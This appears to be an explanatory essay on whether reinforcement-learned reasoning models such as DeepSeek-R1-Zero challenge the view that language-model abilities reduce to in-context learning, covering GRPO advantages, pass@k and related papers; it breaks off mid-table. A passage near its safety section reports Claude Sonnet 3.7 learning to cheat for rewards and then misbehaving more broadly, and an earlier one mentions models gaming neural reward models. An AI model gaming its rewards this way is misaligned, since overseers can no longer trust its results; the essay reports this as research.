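# Reinforcement-learned reasoning models as a test of in-context-learning accounts of emergence

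## The in-context-learning account of emergence and how reasoning models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Since late 2024, developers have further trained many such models by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes attempts at a task and receives a numerical reward when they succeed. The resulting reasoning models write a long chain of thought (the intermediate text before a final answer), and they solve problems in mathematics and programming that earlier models could not. Researchers disagree about whether the training gave the models an ability to reason that they lacked, or only made them more likely to produce solutions they already had the makings of.

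Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that the apparent reasoning of language models comes from memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They found no reasoning ability beyond these. If that holds for language models in general, reasoning models are making better use of the same resources, but if reinforcement learning adds something else, the account is at best incomplete.

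### Base models, instruction tuning and in-context learning

A language model is first trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A model with no further training is called a base model. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Base models often have the relevant knowledge, though. In another of Lambert's examples, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, completes an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with George W. Bush, then continues with text about an executive order, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties.

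Instruction tuning changes this behaviour, so that a model asked for the capital of France answers that it is Paris. Developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only the response tokens count towards the loss. The data can cover many tasks. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) describes FLAN, an early and widely used collection whose makers rewrote 62 public text datasets as instructions. A tuned model has therefore seen many solved tasks, which may partly explain its success on a new test.

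A zero-shot prompt only states the task, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) gives a short few-shot prompt: "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". Ordinary addition would give 11, but LLaMA 3 70B Base, a model without instruction tuning, answers 12, which fits the rule both examples follow, a + b + 1. Learning from examples in the prompt like this, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), is called in-context learning. Some researchers use the term for any use of information in the prompt, but the dispute over emergence concerns the narrower sense of learning from examples.

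In-context learning involves more than recalling familiar answers. Models can sort film reviews correctly when the examples in the prompt swap the labels "positive" and "negative", and even when the labels are "Foo" and "Bar". The ability has limits, however. Bonial and colleagues point to an experiment in which models continued patterns of random tokens, but less well when the tokens were rare in the training data. Researchers have not settled how the network does this. Some liken it to a small training run inside the network as it reads the prompt, while others have found evidence against that description.

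### Taking the examples away

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Three-digit addition is a well-known example. A model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%, according to figures collected in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

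A further condition is that nobody trained the model explicitly for the task. On the project page for their paper, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues illustrate this with natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. If developers train a model on that task and it then does well, it has learned what they taught it. Success on logic puzzles that nobody taught it would meet the condition.

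An earlier, well-known objection to emergence is that the jumps in performance come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear when the scorer gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues doubt this because the partial-credit measure counts tokens, so 2724 scores as nearly correct when the right answer is 9724, even though it is off by 7,000. Lu and colleagues raise a different objection, which does not depend on who is right about scoring. Wei and colleagues had measured many of their emergent abilities with few-shot prompts. Passing such a test does not show whether a large model is reasoning or picking up the task from the examples, an ability that also grows with size.

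Lu and colleagues tested models without examples in the prompt. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, on 22 tasks and four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon), to separate the effect of such examples from the effects of instruction tuning and of prompts that ask for step-by-step working. They accepted correct answers even when the wording differed from what they expected, to avoid counting clumsy phrasing as failure.

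Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on almost every task. One puzzle that base models can solve only with examples gives a few clues about the order of five books on a shelf and asks which book is leftmost. Two tasks still showed emergence without examples. Hindu Knowledge depends on remembered facts, and Nonsense Word Grammar tests command of linguistic form. The account already includes memory and knowledge of language, so these exceptions do little to weaken it.

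Instruction-tuned models were harder to fit into this account because they solve many such tasks from an instruction without examples. The usual explanation was that large models have acquired some reasoning ability and that tuning lets users access it. Lu and colleagues instead proposed implicit in-context learning. They hypothesized that instruction tuning teaches a model to convert an instruction into the form that examples would have supplied, and that the model then solves the task through the mechanism behind in-context learning. In their example, a tuned model asked for 920214 × 2939 behaves as if the prompt had first listed other multiplications with their products. They call this picture naive, do not claim that the model goes through any such list, and leave the actual mechanism to later work.

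They devised a test to distinguish between the two explanations. They compared Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model given no examples, with a GPT model that had no instruction tuning but was given examples. They argued that two such different models would be unlikely to succeed on the same tasks if each had developed its own reasoning, but that their successes should largely coincide if both relied on in-context learning. The overlap was significant.

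This is evidence for a shared mechanism, but it isn't very specific, because some tasks may be easier for anything that has learned from web text. Two models would then succeed on the same tasks even if their mechanisms differed. Bigoulaeva and colleagues later made a closer comparison by tuning 90 models themselves, and found that the tuned models' scores correlate with those of the corresponding base models given examples. This correlation could still hold if tuning added something beyond what the base models can do with examples.

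Lu and colleagues also support their account by pointing out that language models make things up, give answers that depend on how the user words the prompt, and sometimes reach a correct answer through contradictory steps. They argue that a system with real reasoning would do none of this. That seems too strong, because a system that reasons unreliably would show all three weaknesses. The weaknesses are therefore better evidence against reliable reasoning than against reasoning of any kind. Their appeal to simplicity is better. In-context learning is an established fact about these models, and an explanation that needs nothing else has an advantage until some result requires more.

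These experiments used older models. Lu and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, which they describe as the model behind ChatGPT without the chat format. They could not test GPT-4 because OpenAI had not released its base version, but they expected their findings to hold for it. None of the models tested had been trained as a reasoning model, so Berti and colleagues question how far the results apply to newer systems such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

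The paper appeared at a conference in August 2024. A University of Bath press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), added a forecast that growing models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024. The announcement did not strictly refute the forecast, which was about growth in size, because the new model's gains came from a different kind of training. But it did shift the debate to training that the paper's experiments had not covered. Bonial and colleagues, who include one member of the original team, Tayyar Madabushi, have since widened the account into what they call context-directed extrapolation.

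### Rewards that a program can check

Lambert divides the training that follows the base model into three types. Instruction tuning comes first. Preference tuning then adjusts the style of the responses, usually with a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to predict which of two responses people prefer. The newest type is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented family of models. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks each answer the model samples for a problem. A correct answer earns a fixed reward, and any other earns zero. For mathematics problems the program compares the final result with the known one, and for programming problems it runs the submitted code on test cases.

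OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The company wrote that it had applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the model's chain of thought, and that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for secondary-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one answer per problem, while GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved 12%. o1's score rose to 83% when the most common of 64 answers was taken, and to 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 answers.

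The gap between GPT-4o's 12% and o1's 74% is poor evidence of what changed between the models. OpenAI compared two finished products and did not present GPT-4o as o1's starting point, so the gap does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI also gave no details of the algorithm and chose not to show users the raw chains of thought.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more, first in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) and then in a Nature version by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (September 2025). The report covers two models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the more useful one for understanding what reinforcement learning does, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without first training it on worked solutions. Guo and colleagues skipped that stage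 because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model could discover.

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero a plain template that required a reasoning process and then an answer, in marked sections, but did not prescribe how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to keeping to the format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen models in long training runs learn to earn high rewards from them without doing the task well.

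During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem. Voting over several answers raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and began to include checking, backtracking and trying other approaches. The model's only training between the first and last scores was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the rise can't be explained by someone showing it how to write such solutions during this stage.

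### One training step

DeepSeek used an algorithm with the name group relative policy optimization (GRPO). "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the thing that chooses actions, in this case the language model. The idea is to judge each answer against other answers to the same problem. The model samples a group of answers, the checker assigns each a reward r, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each answer:

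advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model samples eight answers to one problem and two are correct. Leaving the format reward aside, the rewards are two ones and six zeros. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

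The pattern for other groups of eight follows from the same formula:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A lone correct answer gets the strongest push upwards. When all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens when all eight are right. (With a standard deviation of zero the formula would divide zero by zero, which programs usually avoid by adding a tiny constant to the denominator.)

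Two mechanisms limit how far a single step changes the model. The first compares each answer's probability under the model being updated with its probability under the model that produced it. Once that ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further brings no benefit. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. In R1-Zero's training, this penalty was light, with a coefficient of 0.001. Guo and colleagues also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but didn't keep the model close to its starting point.

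The actual run was a much bigger version of the example. Each of its 10,400 steps used 32 problems with 16 answers apiece, or 512 answers per step and about 5.3 million in total. Guo and colleagues first allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, then doubled the limit after step 8,200, when both accuracy and answer length jumped.

The advantage applies to the answer as a whole, so when a chain of thought ends in the right result, the algorithm makes a page of wandering more probable along with the one useful idea, and when a sound approach is spoiled by a slip in the last line, it makes the whole chain less probable. Useful steps become more probable overall only because, over very many samples, they appear more often in chains that reach the right result.

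Dividing by the standard deviation has drawn criticism because it gives extra weight to groups in which almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong, which may bias training toward very easy or very hard problems. Lambert reports that some developers, including those of Magistral and MiMo, normalize over the whole batch of problems instead. Many have also dropped the penalty for drift to let the model explore more.

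### What the training can and cannot reach

Because of the zero row in the table, many developers filter their training problems before a large run. They sample a number of answers to each problem, often 16 or so, and keep the problems that the starting model solves between about 20% and 80% of the time. The model learns little from problems outside that range. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts include at least one success about 15% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, that falls to about 0.16%, and nearly every group of attempts on the problem is wasted.

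This seems to support the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, making correct answers more likely when the model could already produce them. The algorithm can only reinforce what the model itself has written. Guo and colleagues lean towards this reading when they conclude that pre-trained models already hold "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" and speak of unlocking it, but elsewhere in the same paper they write of new reasoning capabilities emerging.

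The argument from the algorithm is weaker than it looks, however, because the model that generates the answers changes with every update. A problem that the model could not solve at first may later get a few correct answers in each group, because the model has become good at some of the steps the problem requires. Repeated small gains of this kind could take the model far from the base model, or they could stop early. The update rule allows both outcomes, so deciding between them requires measurements, such as counting the problems that the base model solves at least once in many attempts (pass@k, where k is the number of attempts).

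R1-Zero also behaves differently from the final R1, and the evidence from the two is easy to confuse. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. AIME accuracy at that stage was 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's. A round of reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language, raised it to 74.0%. Further supervised training on a mixture of reasoning and other material raised it to 78.1%, and a last round of reinforcement learning, partly for helpfulness and harmlessness, raised it to 79.8%. The finished R1 scores about the same as R1-Zero on this exam, but its abilities do not come from reinforcement learning alone, because it also had examples of reasoning to imitate.

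In the Nature paper, Guo and colleagues report that few-shot prompts consistently made R1 worse, and they advise users to describe the problem without examples. Lu and colleagues' base models, by contrast, could do very little without examples. This difference does not establish that R1 works without in-context learning. If tuned models supply their own implicit context, as the hypothesis holds, outside examples might well interfere. But R1's performance does not collapse when the examples are removed, so the original experiment cannot be used to show that a model like R1 depends on in-context learning.

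Training recipes have since become more complicated. Lambert describes how developers of several recent models use reinforcement learning to train specialists in separate domains, then merge them by distillation, in which one model learns from the output of stronger ones. Kimi K3 has nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. Comparing such a model with its base does not show what reinforcement learning contributed, because the final model learned partly from the specialists' output. R1-Zero allows an unusually clean comparison because it has a single base model and one stage of training, with published scores from before and after that stage.

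## What the account says about reasoning models and what would count against it

Bonial and colleagues published the wider version of the account in May 2025, eight months after OpenAI announced o1, and they apply it to o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as well as to older models. They place it between two popular views. The first is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that only produces statistically likely text. Their evidence against this is that the base model followed the rule a + b + 1, even though the ordinary sum is almost certainly the more likely continuation. The second is that large models have developed general, human-like reasoning. Bonial and colleagues find no good evidence for this.

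### Context-directed extrapolation

Training leaves a model with what Bonial and colleagues call priors, which are expectations drawn from patterns in the data. The model answers by extrapolating from these priors, and the prompt determines which ones it uses. A base model needs examples in the prompt, while an instruction-tuned model can work from the instruction alone. If the prompt brings up the wrong priors, or the training data contained nothing relevant, the model hallucinates, writing something fluent but false.

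They borrow a scheme from education research to describe how far such a process can go. Krathwohl's revision of Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies what students should learn to do, has six levels: Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. The higher levels depend on the lower ones. Remember means retrieving knowledge from memory. Understand covers explaining, comparing and classifying things when someone has already supplied the idea that groups them. They use Apply to mean taking that knowledge to new material where nobody has pointed out the idea. A pupil who can explain what a verb is and pick out familiar verbs is at Understand, while a linguist who works out the parts of speech of an unfamiliar language is at Apply.

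They hold that language models stop at Understand. A model that reads a definition of the invented phrase "winking at pringles" (to indulge in frivolity) can interpret the phrase in new sentences, but the user supplied the meaning. They say the same of few-shot prompts, because whoever writes the examples has already done the Apply part by finding the generalization, and the model only has to follow it.

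This argument does not carry over easily to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had no worked solutions to follow during that stage, so no person picked out the method for each kind of problem. A defender of the account can reasonably answer that the base model had read a vast number of human solutions and that the rewards taught it which ones to draw on. The training data would then have to do what the user's examples did before, and experiments are needed to establish whether the data are enough.

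Bonial and colleagues argue that o1 and R1 do not differ in kind from earlier models because the newer models sometimes reach right answers through wrong steps, still hallucinate, and fail on altered versions of tasks they can otherwise do. As with the older models that Lu and colleagues tested, wrong steps and hallucination are mainly evidence against reliable reasoning. Failure on altered tasks is better evidence for the claim, because a system that understands the logic of a problem should still solve it after a change that leaves the logic intact.

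Much of the paper's direct evidence comes from models without this kind of training. The best models on a children's test of spotting a social blunder were versions of Flan-T5, which scored 0.4, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. A later version of the paper discusses "thinking models", but the training method it names for them is group distributional preference optimization, which fits a model to human preferences and is not the method that produced R1-Zero.

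### Tuned models and their base models

The best experimental support for the idea that further training adds little comes from Bigoulaeva and colleagues. Their 90 tuned models derive from LLaMA-2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and Mistral, with 7 billion. They drew the training data from 37 tasks and compared five settings:

| Setting | Model | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base Direct | Base model | None (the control) |
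| Gold-Pipeline | Base model | Correct ones from the task's own training data |
| FLAN Direct | Tuned in the usual way | None |
| SampleGen Direct | Tuned to write examples of the task along with its answer | None |
| SampleGen-Pipeline | Base model | Those that the SampleGen model wrote |

SampleGen has the model write out examples, making explicit a process that implicit in-context learning is supposed to carry out internally. A model could write good examples without using them, so the researchers also gave the examples to a base model to see whether they helped.

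The correlation between the tuned models' scores and those of the base models given examples held for every model family and size tested. It also held for harder prompts, including some in Scottish Gaelic, on which both kinds of model did badly. Replacing the labels "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2" made both kinds worse. Bigoulaeva and colleagues take this as a sign that both rely on associations from the pretraining data, which meaningful labels help to retrieve.

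They measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the tasks and disregards the size of the scores. For n tasks without ties, where d is the difference between a task's two ranks, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a base model scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 on four tasks and the tuned model scores 60, 70, 80 and 90. Every rank difference d is zero, so ρ is 1, its maximum, even though tuning added 50 points on every task. A high correlation therefore shows only that the same tasks are relatively easy for both models.

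Their result on six tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests, bears more directly on the question. The tuning data contained nothing from these tasks' categories, and Wei and colleagues had listed three of the six as emergent. The tuned models solved none of the tasks that the base models failed when given examples. The account predicts this, but six tasks and models of at most 13 billion parameters are a narrow basis for inferring a general limit. The researchers also could not rule out that some test material was in the pretraining data.

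None of the 90 models had been trained with reinforcement learning. A similar study of reasoning models could compare three settings: DeepSeek-V3 Base given examples with full worked solutions, the same base model given solutions that R1-Zero had written for similar problems, and R1-Zero given only the question. All three would need the same limit on answer length, and some of the tasks would have to be far from mathematics and programming. If R1-Zero solved no tasks that the base model failed with examples, the conclusion about instruction tuning would extend to reinforcement learning. If it solved several, the training would have done more than replace the examples.

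Nobody appears to have published this study as of December 2026. The closest is *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which intervenes on the base model of one reinforcement-trained model. It tests whether methods for drawing reasoning out of the base model can account for the trained model's gain on hard competition problems when the base model may generate as much text as the trained one. It covers one pair of models and one kind of problem, whereas Bigoulaeva and colleagues' design depends on a wide range of tasks.

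*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines examples with rewards by putting solved examples into many of the prompts early in training and gradually removing them. On Q, a programming language with unusual syntax, the success rate rose from 5.0% to 26.3%, and the gains remained after the examples were gone. The paper concludes that the model acquired a lasting capability and was not relying on examples. But under the hypothesis of implicit in-context learning, a trained model also stops needing examples, so the result fits both explanations.

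### Three separate claims

The account consists of three claims: that models show no reasoning on a task without examples of it or training for it, that further training adds only extrapolation from training data, and that models therefore have no hidden dangerous abilities. The evidence could support one of these claims and count against another.

High scores after reinforcement learning do not count against the account's claim about emergence, because the account does not define an ability as emergent if someone explicitly trained it. Bonial and colleagues give the example of a model trained to play chess. Even if it beat every human, they would not credit it with general reasoning, since it has not applied its knowledge to a new kind of material. By the same standard, R1-Zero's gains on AIME show only that training on mathematics problems works. Bonial and colleagues ask for clear success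 outside the training domain. A model that learned to answer questions about social situations at work and could then handle situations at home would not meet this standard, because it would have generalized only within a narrow domain.

The phrase "explicitly trained" is vague, because it could cover only the rewarded behaviour or also whatever helps with the task. R1-Zero began to go back over its work although nobody rewarded it for doing so. Berti and colleagues describe a similar case from Ye and colleagues (2025), who added a reward that only encouraged longer answers with explicit steps. The models started to backtrack, check themselves and try alternative arguments. Such habits are emergent only under the narrower reading of "explicitly trained".

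Berti and colleagues take a more generous view, concluding that planning, self-reflection and strategic thinking have become emergent abilities in reasoning models. They cite large gaps in test scores. On ARC-AGI, which tests adapting to unfamiliar problems, they report 88% for OpenAI's o3, 13.33% for o1 and 5% for GPT-4o. These scores show that o3 does far better, but not which ability made the difference, and most of the gap is between o3 and o1, which is also a reasoning model.

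Elsewhere the survey adopts a stricter standard from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025): an ability is most convincingly emergent when researchers can find a compact mechanism inside the network that explains it. Test scores alone do not meet that standard. The survey does report a mechanism for abstract reasoning, which Yang and colleagues (2025) found in models such as Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Some parts of the network turn tokens into abstract variables, others work out a rule such as ABA or ABB, and others turn the predicted variable back into a token. But the models in those experiments pick up the rule from the prompt, so the finding helps explain in-context learning and is not evidence that reinforcement learning produced planning.

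### From no emergent reasoning to no hidden dangers

Lu and colleagues conclude on their project page that developers can deploy these models without worrying about latent hazardous abilities or an existential threat. The University of Bath press release calls the models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". The danger they have in mind is a model that starts to reason and plan without being asked. They argue that a model has no such latent ability if everything it does comes from memory, command of language and the task in the prompt.

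Gurevych, who led the research, is more careful in the same press release. She says the results do not mean that AI is no threat, only that the evidence does not show that complex thinking skills tied to specific threats have emerged. She also says that people can control how the models learn. The team accepts that people can misuse the models, for example to produce fake news or commit fraud.

Reinforcement learning can undermine the conclusion about safety even if it never produces an ability that counts as emergent under the account. Whether a model can plan matters much more for safety than how it gained that ability. If training makes a model good at planning long programming tasks, the model may also be able to plan other things. According to Berti and colleagues, o3-mini was the first model that OpenAI rated a medium risk for autonomy.

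A defender could say that abilities trained on purpose are at least not hidden, since the developers know what they rewarded, but this holds only if training produces nothing they didn't intend. Berti and colleagues summarize experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 learned during reinforcement learning to earn rewards by cheating. The model also became misaligned in ways that went well beyond cheating. This wider misbehaviour stayed flat for about 50 training steps, then rose sharply. Telling the model during training that such cheating was acceptable reduced it by 75% to 90%. The researchers could therefore largely control the problem, but only after they had found it, which is a weaker assurance than the press release gave.

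### What counts as a new ability

Reinforcement learning puts the claim about training to a direct test, since it is a form of further training with large effects. Much of the disagreement over the results comes from different uses of the word "new". Bonial and colleagues do not go through the possible meanings one by one, but their position implies a prediction for each:

| What training might add | What context-directed extrapolation predicts |
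|---|---|
| Reliability: more frequent success on problems that the base model sometimes solves | Large gains, because the model draws on the right priors more often |
| Reach: solutions that the base model never finds in a feasible number of attempts | Possible where the method resembles something in the training data |
| Composition: known skills combined into a solution that none of them gives alone | Some success, declining as the combinations become less familiar |
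| Atomic skills: single operations that the base model cannot do | None, unless the training data contain the skill |
| Transfer: better results on tasks outside the reinforcement learning | Gains on similar tasks and little elsewhere |

Gains in reliability are the easiest for the account to explain. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school-level word problems that the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose the most likely next token, and got right afterwards. With random sampling, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts each even before reinforcement learning, and 23.5% of single attempts succeeded. Reinforcement learning made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

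This fits the claim about emergence less well, because a base model that solves such problems in almost a quarter of its attempts is already doing something that looks like arithmetic reasoning. A defender of the claim has to attribute that to examples in the prompt or to similar solutions in the pretraining data.

The idea of reach needs a limit on the number of attempts, because a language model gives every possible token some probability above zero and so could in principle write any solution. If the chance of success on one attempt is a small number p, an even chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p attempts. Suppose a solution depends on 30 decisions and the base model makes each one correctly half the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all 30 right is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. If training raises the chance for each decision to 95%, the chance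 of getting all 30 right rises to 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Training can therefore bring a solution within practical reach merely by raising the probability of choices the base model already makes.

Improving the separate steps can therefore let a model produce whole solutions for the first time. This helps in interpreting two papers that seem to contradict each other. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that RLVR elicits no new reasoning abilities and that all the reasoning paths are already in the base model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning in stages achieved complete success on a family of synthetic problems, and presents this as evidence that such training can uncover new strategies. Context-directed extrapolation is consistent with both results as long as the steps of the new strategies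 were familiar.

For composition, it matters how the new problems differ from those in training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) distinguishes depth, which is solving problems that need longer chains of operations than any in training, from breadth, which is solving problems with a familiar structure in an unfamiliar setting. Success in depth fits the word "extrapolation" fairly well, since a model that learned to chain four operations and then chains six is continuing a pattern. Success in breadth would be harder to explain. The account attributes failures on altered tasks to a dependence on familiar settings and wording, so a model that performed equally well in any setting would contradict it.

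A new atomic skill would be the clearest evidence against the account, because the model would have no prior to extrapolate from. But this is hard to demonstrate in a commercial model, because its pretraining data are too large and too secret for anyone to show that the skill was absent from them.

Bonial and colleagues ask for evidence of transfer to tasks that are sufficiently different from those used in training. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tested four kinds of logical reasoning on problems outside the range covered by reinforcement learning. For deduction, induction and analogy, the gains outside the range were about 50% to 70% of the gains inside it. For abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to its likely explanation, the average effect outside the range was negative, and six of the ten training mixtures left the model significantly worse on these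 problems than it was before reinforcement learning. Performance on deduction correlated with performance on abduction, and performance on induction with performance on analogy, but three of the six pairs of tasks were only weakly correlated.

These gains are too large to be explained by memorized answers. But their unevenness fits the account better than the idea that reinforcement learning creates one general ability to reason, which should have helped more evenly. The problems outside the range were still of the four kinds under study, so they were not the distant tasks that Bonial and colleagues have in mind.

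### Whether any result could refute the account

Bonial and colleagues count every stage of training as a source of priors, including instruction tuning and safety training, and the later version of their paper extends this to post-training in general. An obvious objection is that if reinforcement learning supplies priors too, then whatever R1-Zero learned from its rewards is a prior by definition, everything it does afterwards is extrapolation, and no success could count against the account.

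Their conditions for demonstrating Apply have the same problem. A tester has to make sure that memory is not the likely explanation for a success and that context-directed extrapolation could not have produced it. Newly written problems can largely rule out memory as the explanation, but nobody can rule out extrapolation without a statement of how far it can go.

They reply that extrapolation and in-context learning are both well established and should serve as the explanation "unless evidence to the contrary emerges". The later version of the paper makes the account easier to test by setting out two predictions and a result that would falsify them. It proposes tests with small edits that reverse the right answer to a problem but otherwise keep its wording, or that replace familiar names with unfamiliar ones. It also proposes checking whether a model can use a new definition in a context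 with a different structure. The account implies that models should fail on such tests, so steady success would count against it.

The argument from simplicity is weaker for reasoning models than for the models Lu and colleagues tested. For base models, the rival explanation had to assume an ability to reason that nobody had trained and whose origin nobody could explain. R1-Zero's training, however, strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. If reasoning leads to correct answers more often than its substitutes do, this training would probably favour it, which would explain where the ability came from.

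The objection does not apply to a narrower version of the account, which counts as priors only what the model had before reinforcement learning began. Every method R1-Zero uses must then come from material the base model had already absorbed. The base model should show the parts of those methods when it gets good examples or enough attempts, and performance should improve little on tasks far from the training problems. Experiments can prove these predictions wrong. The broad version, in which rewards also create priors, cannot be refuted, but it is compatible with reasoning of any strength as long as somebody trained the model for it, so its defenders can no longer use it to argue that models have no dangerous abilities.

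## Comparing trained and base models over many attempts

If reinforcement learning only makes better use of what a base model has already learned, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This is ordinary accuracy at k = 1, but at k = 256 or 1,024 it comes closer to measuring the share of problems a model can solve at all.

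### How pass@k works

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score for a whole test is the average over its problems. On a test with two problems, a base model might solve each one 2% of the time, while a trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

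| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 50.0% |
| 35 | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 50.0% |

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 2% of attempts. Training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. The trained model is better for a single answer, but from 35 attempts onwards the base model solves more of the test. The gain on the first problem, which researchers call sharpening, hardly affects pass@256, because a 2% success rate already makes a correct answer nearly certain within 256 attempts. The loss on the second problem roughly halves pass@256 and narrows the set of problems the model can solve.

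In practice nobody knows p. Researchers draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of k of those answers includes at least one correct answer:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of four answers is correct, C(3, 2) = 3 of the C(4, 2) = 6 possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.5. Using all n answers gives a steadier estimate than drawing only k, but this advantage disappears at k = n, where the estimate for each problem is either 1 or 0. Much of the dispute concerns the end of the curve near k = n. On an exam like AIME, with 30 problems, each problem solved at k = n adds 3.3 percentage points to the score.

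Pass@k also makes it hard for training to show a gain at large k. A problem that a model solves in one of every eight attempts already has a pass@256 of practically 100%. Training by reinforcement learning relies mostly on problems that the model sometimes solves, and on those it can lower pass@256 but not raise it. Any rise has to come from problems that the model almost never solves.

### The crossing curves

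*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University released in April 2025, made this comparison central to the debate. Its mathematics experiments covered Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the LLaMA-3.1 base model with 8 billion. SimpleRLZoo, an open project, had trained versions of these models with GRPO on school and competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added two trained models that were unusually strong on AIME, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. For programming and image problems, they used starting models that already had some training beyond the base model, because open projects in those areas seldom apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

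Both models in each pair received the same prompt and sampling settings. On mathematics problems they could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, and on the hardest tests they had up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

On every benchmark, the trained model led at small k, but its base model overtook it somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the trained model initially led by nearly 30 points, but the base model still overtook it.

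Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
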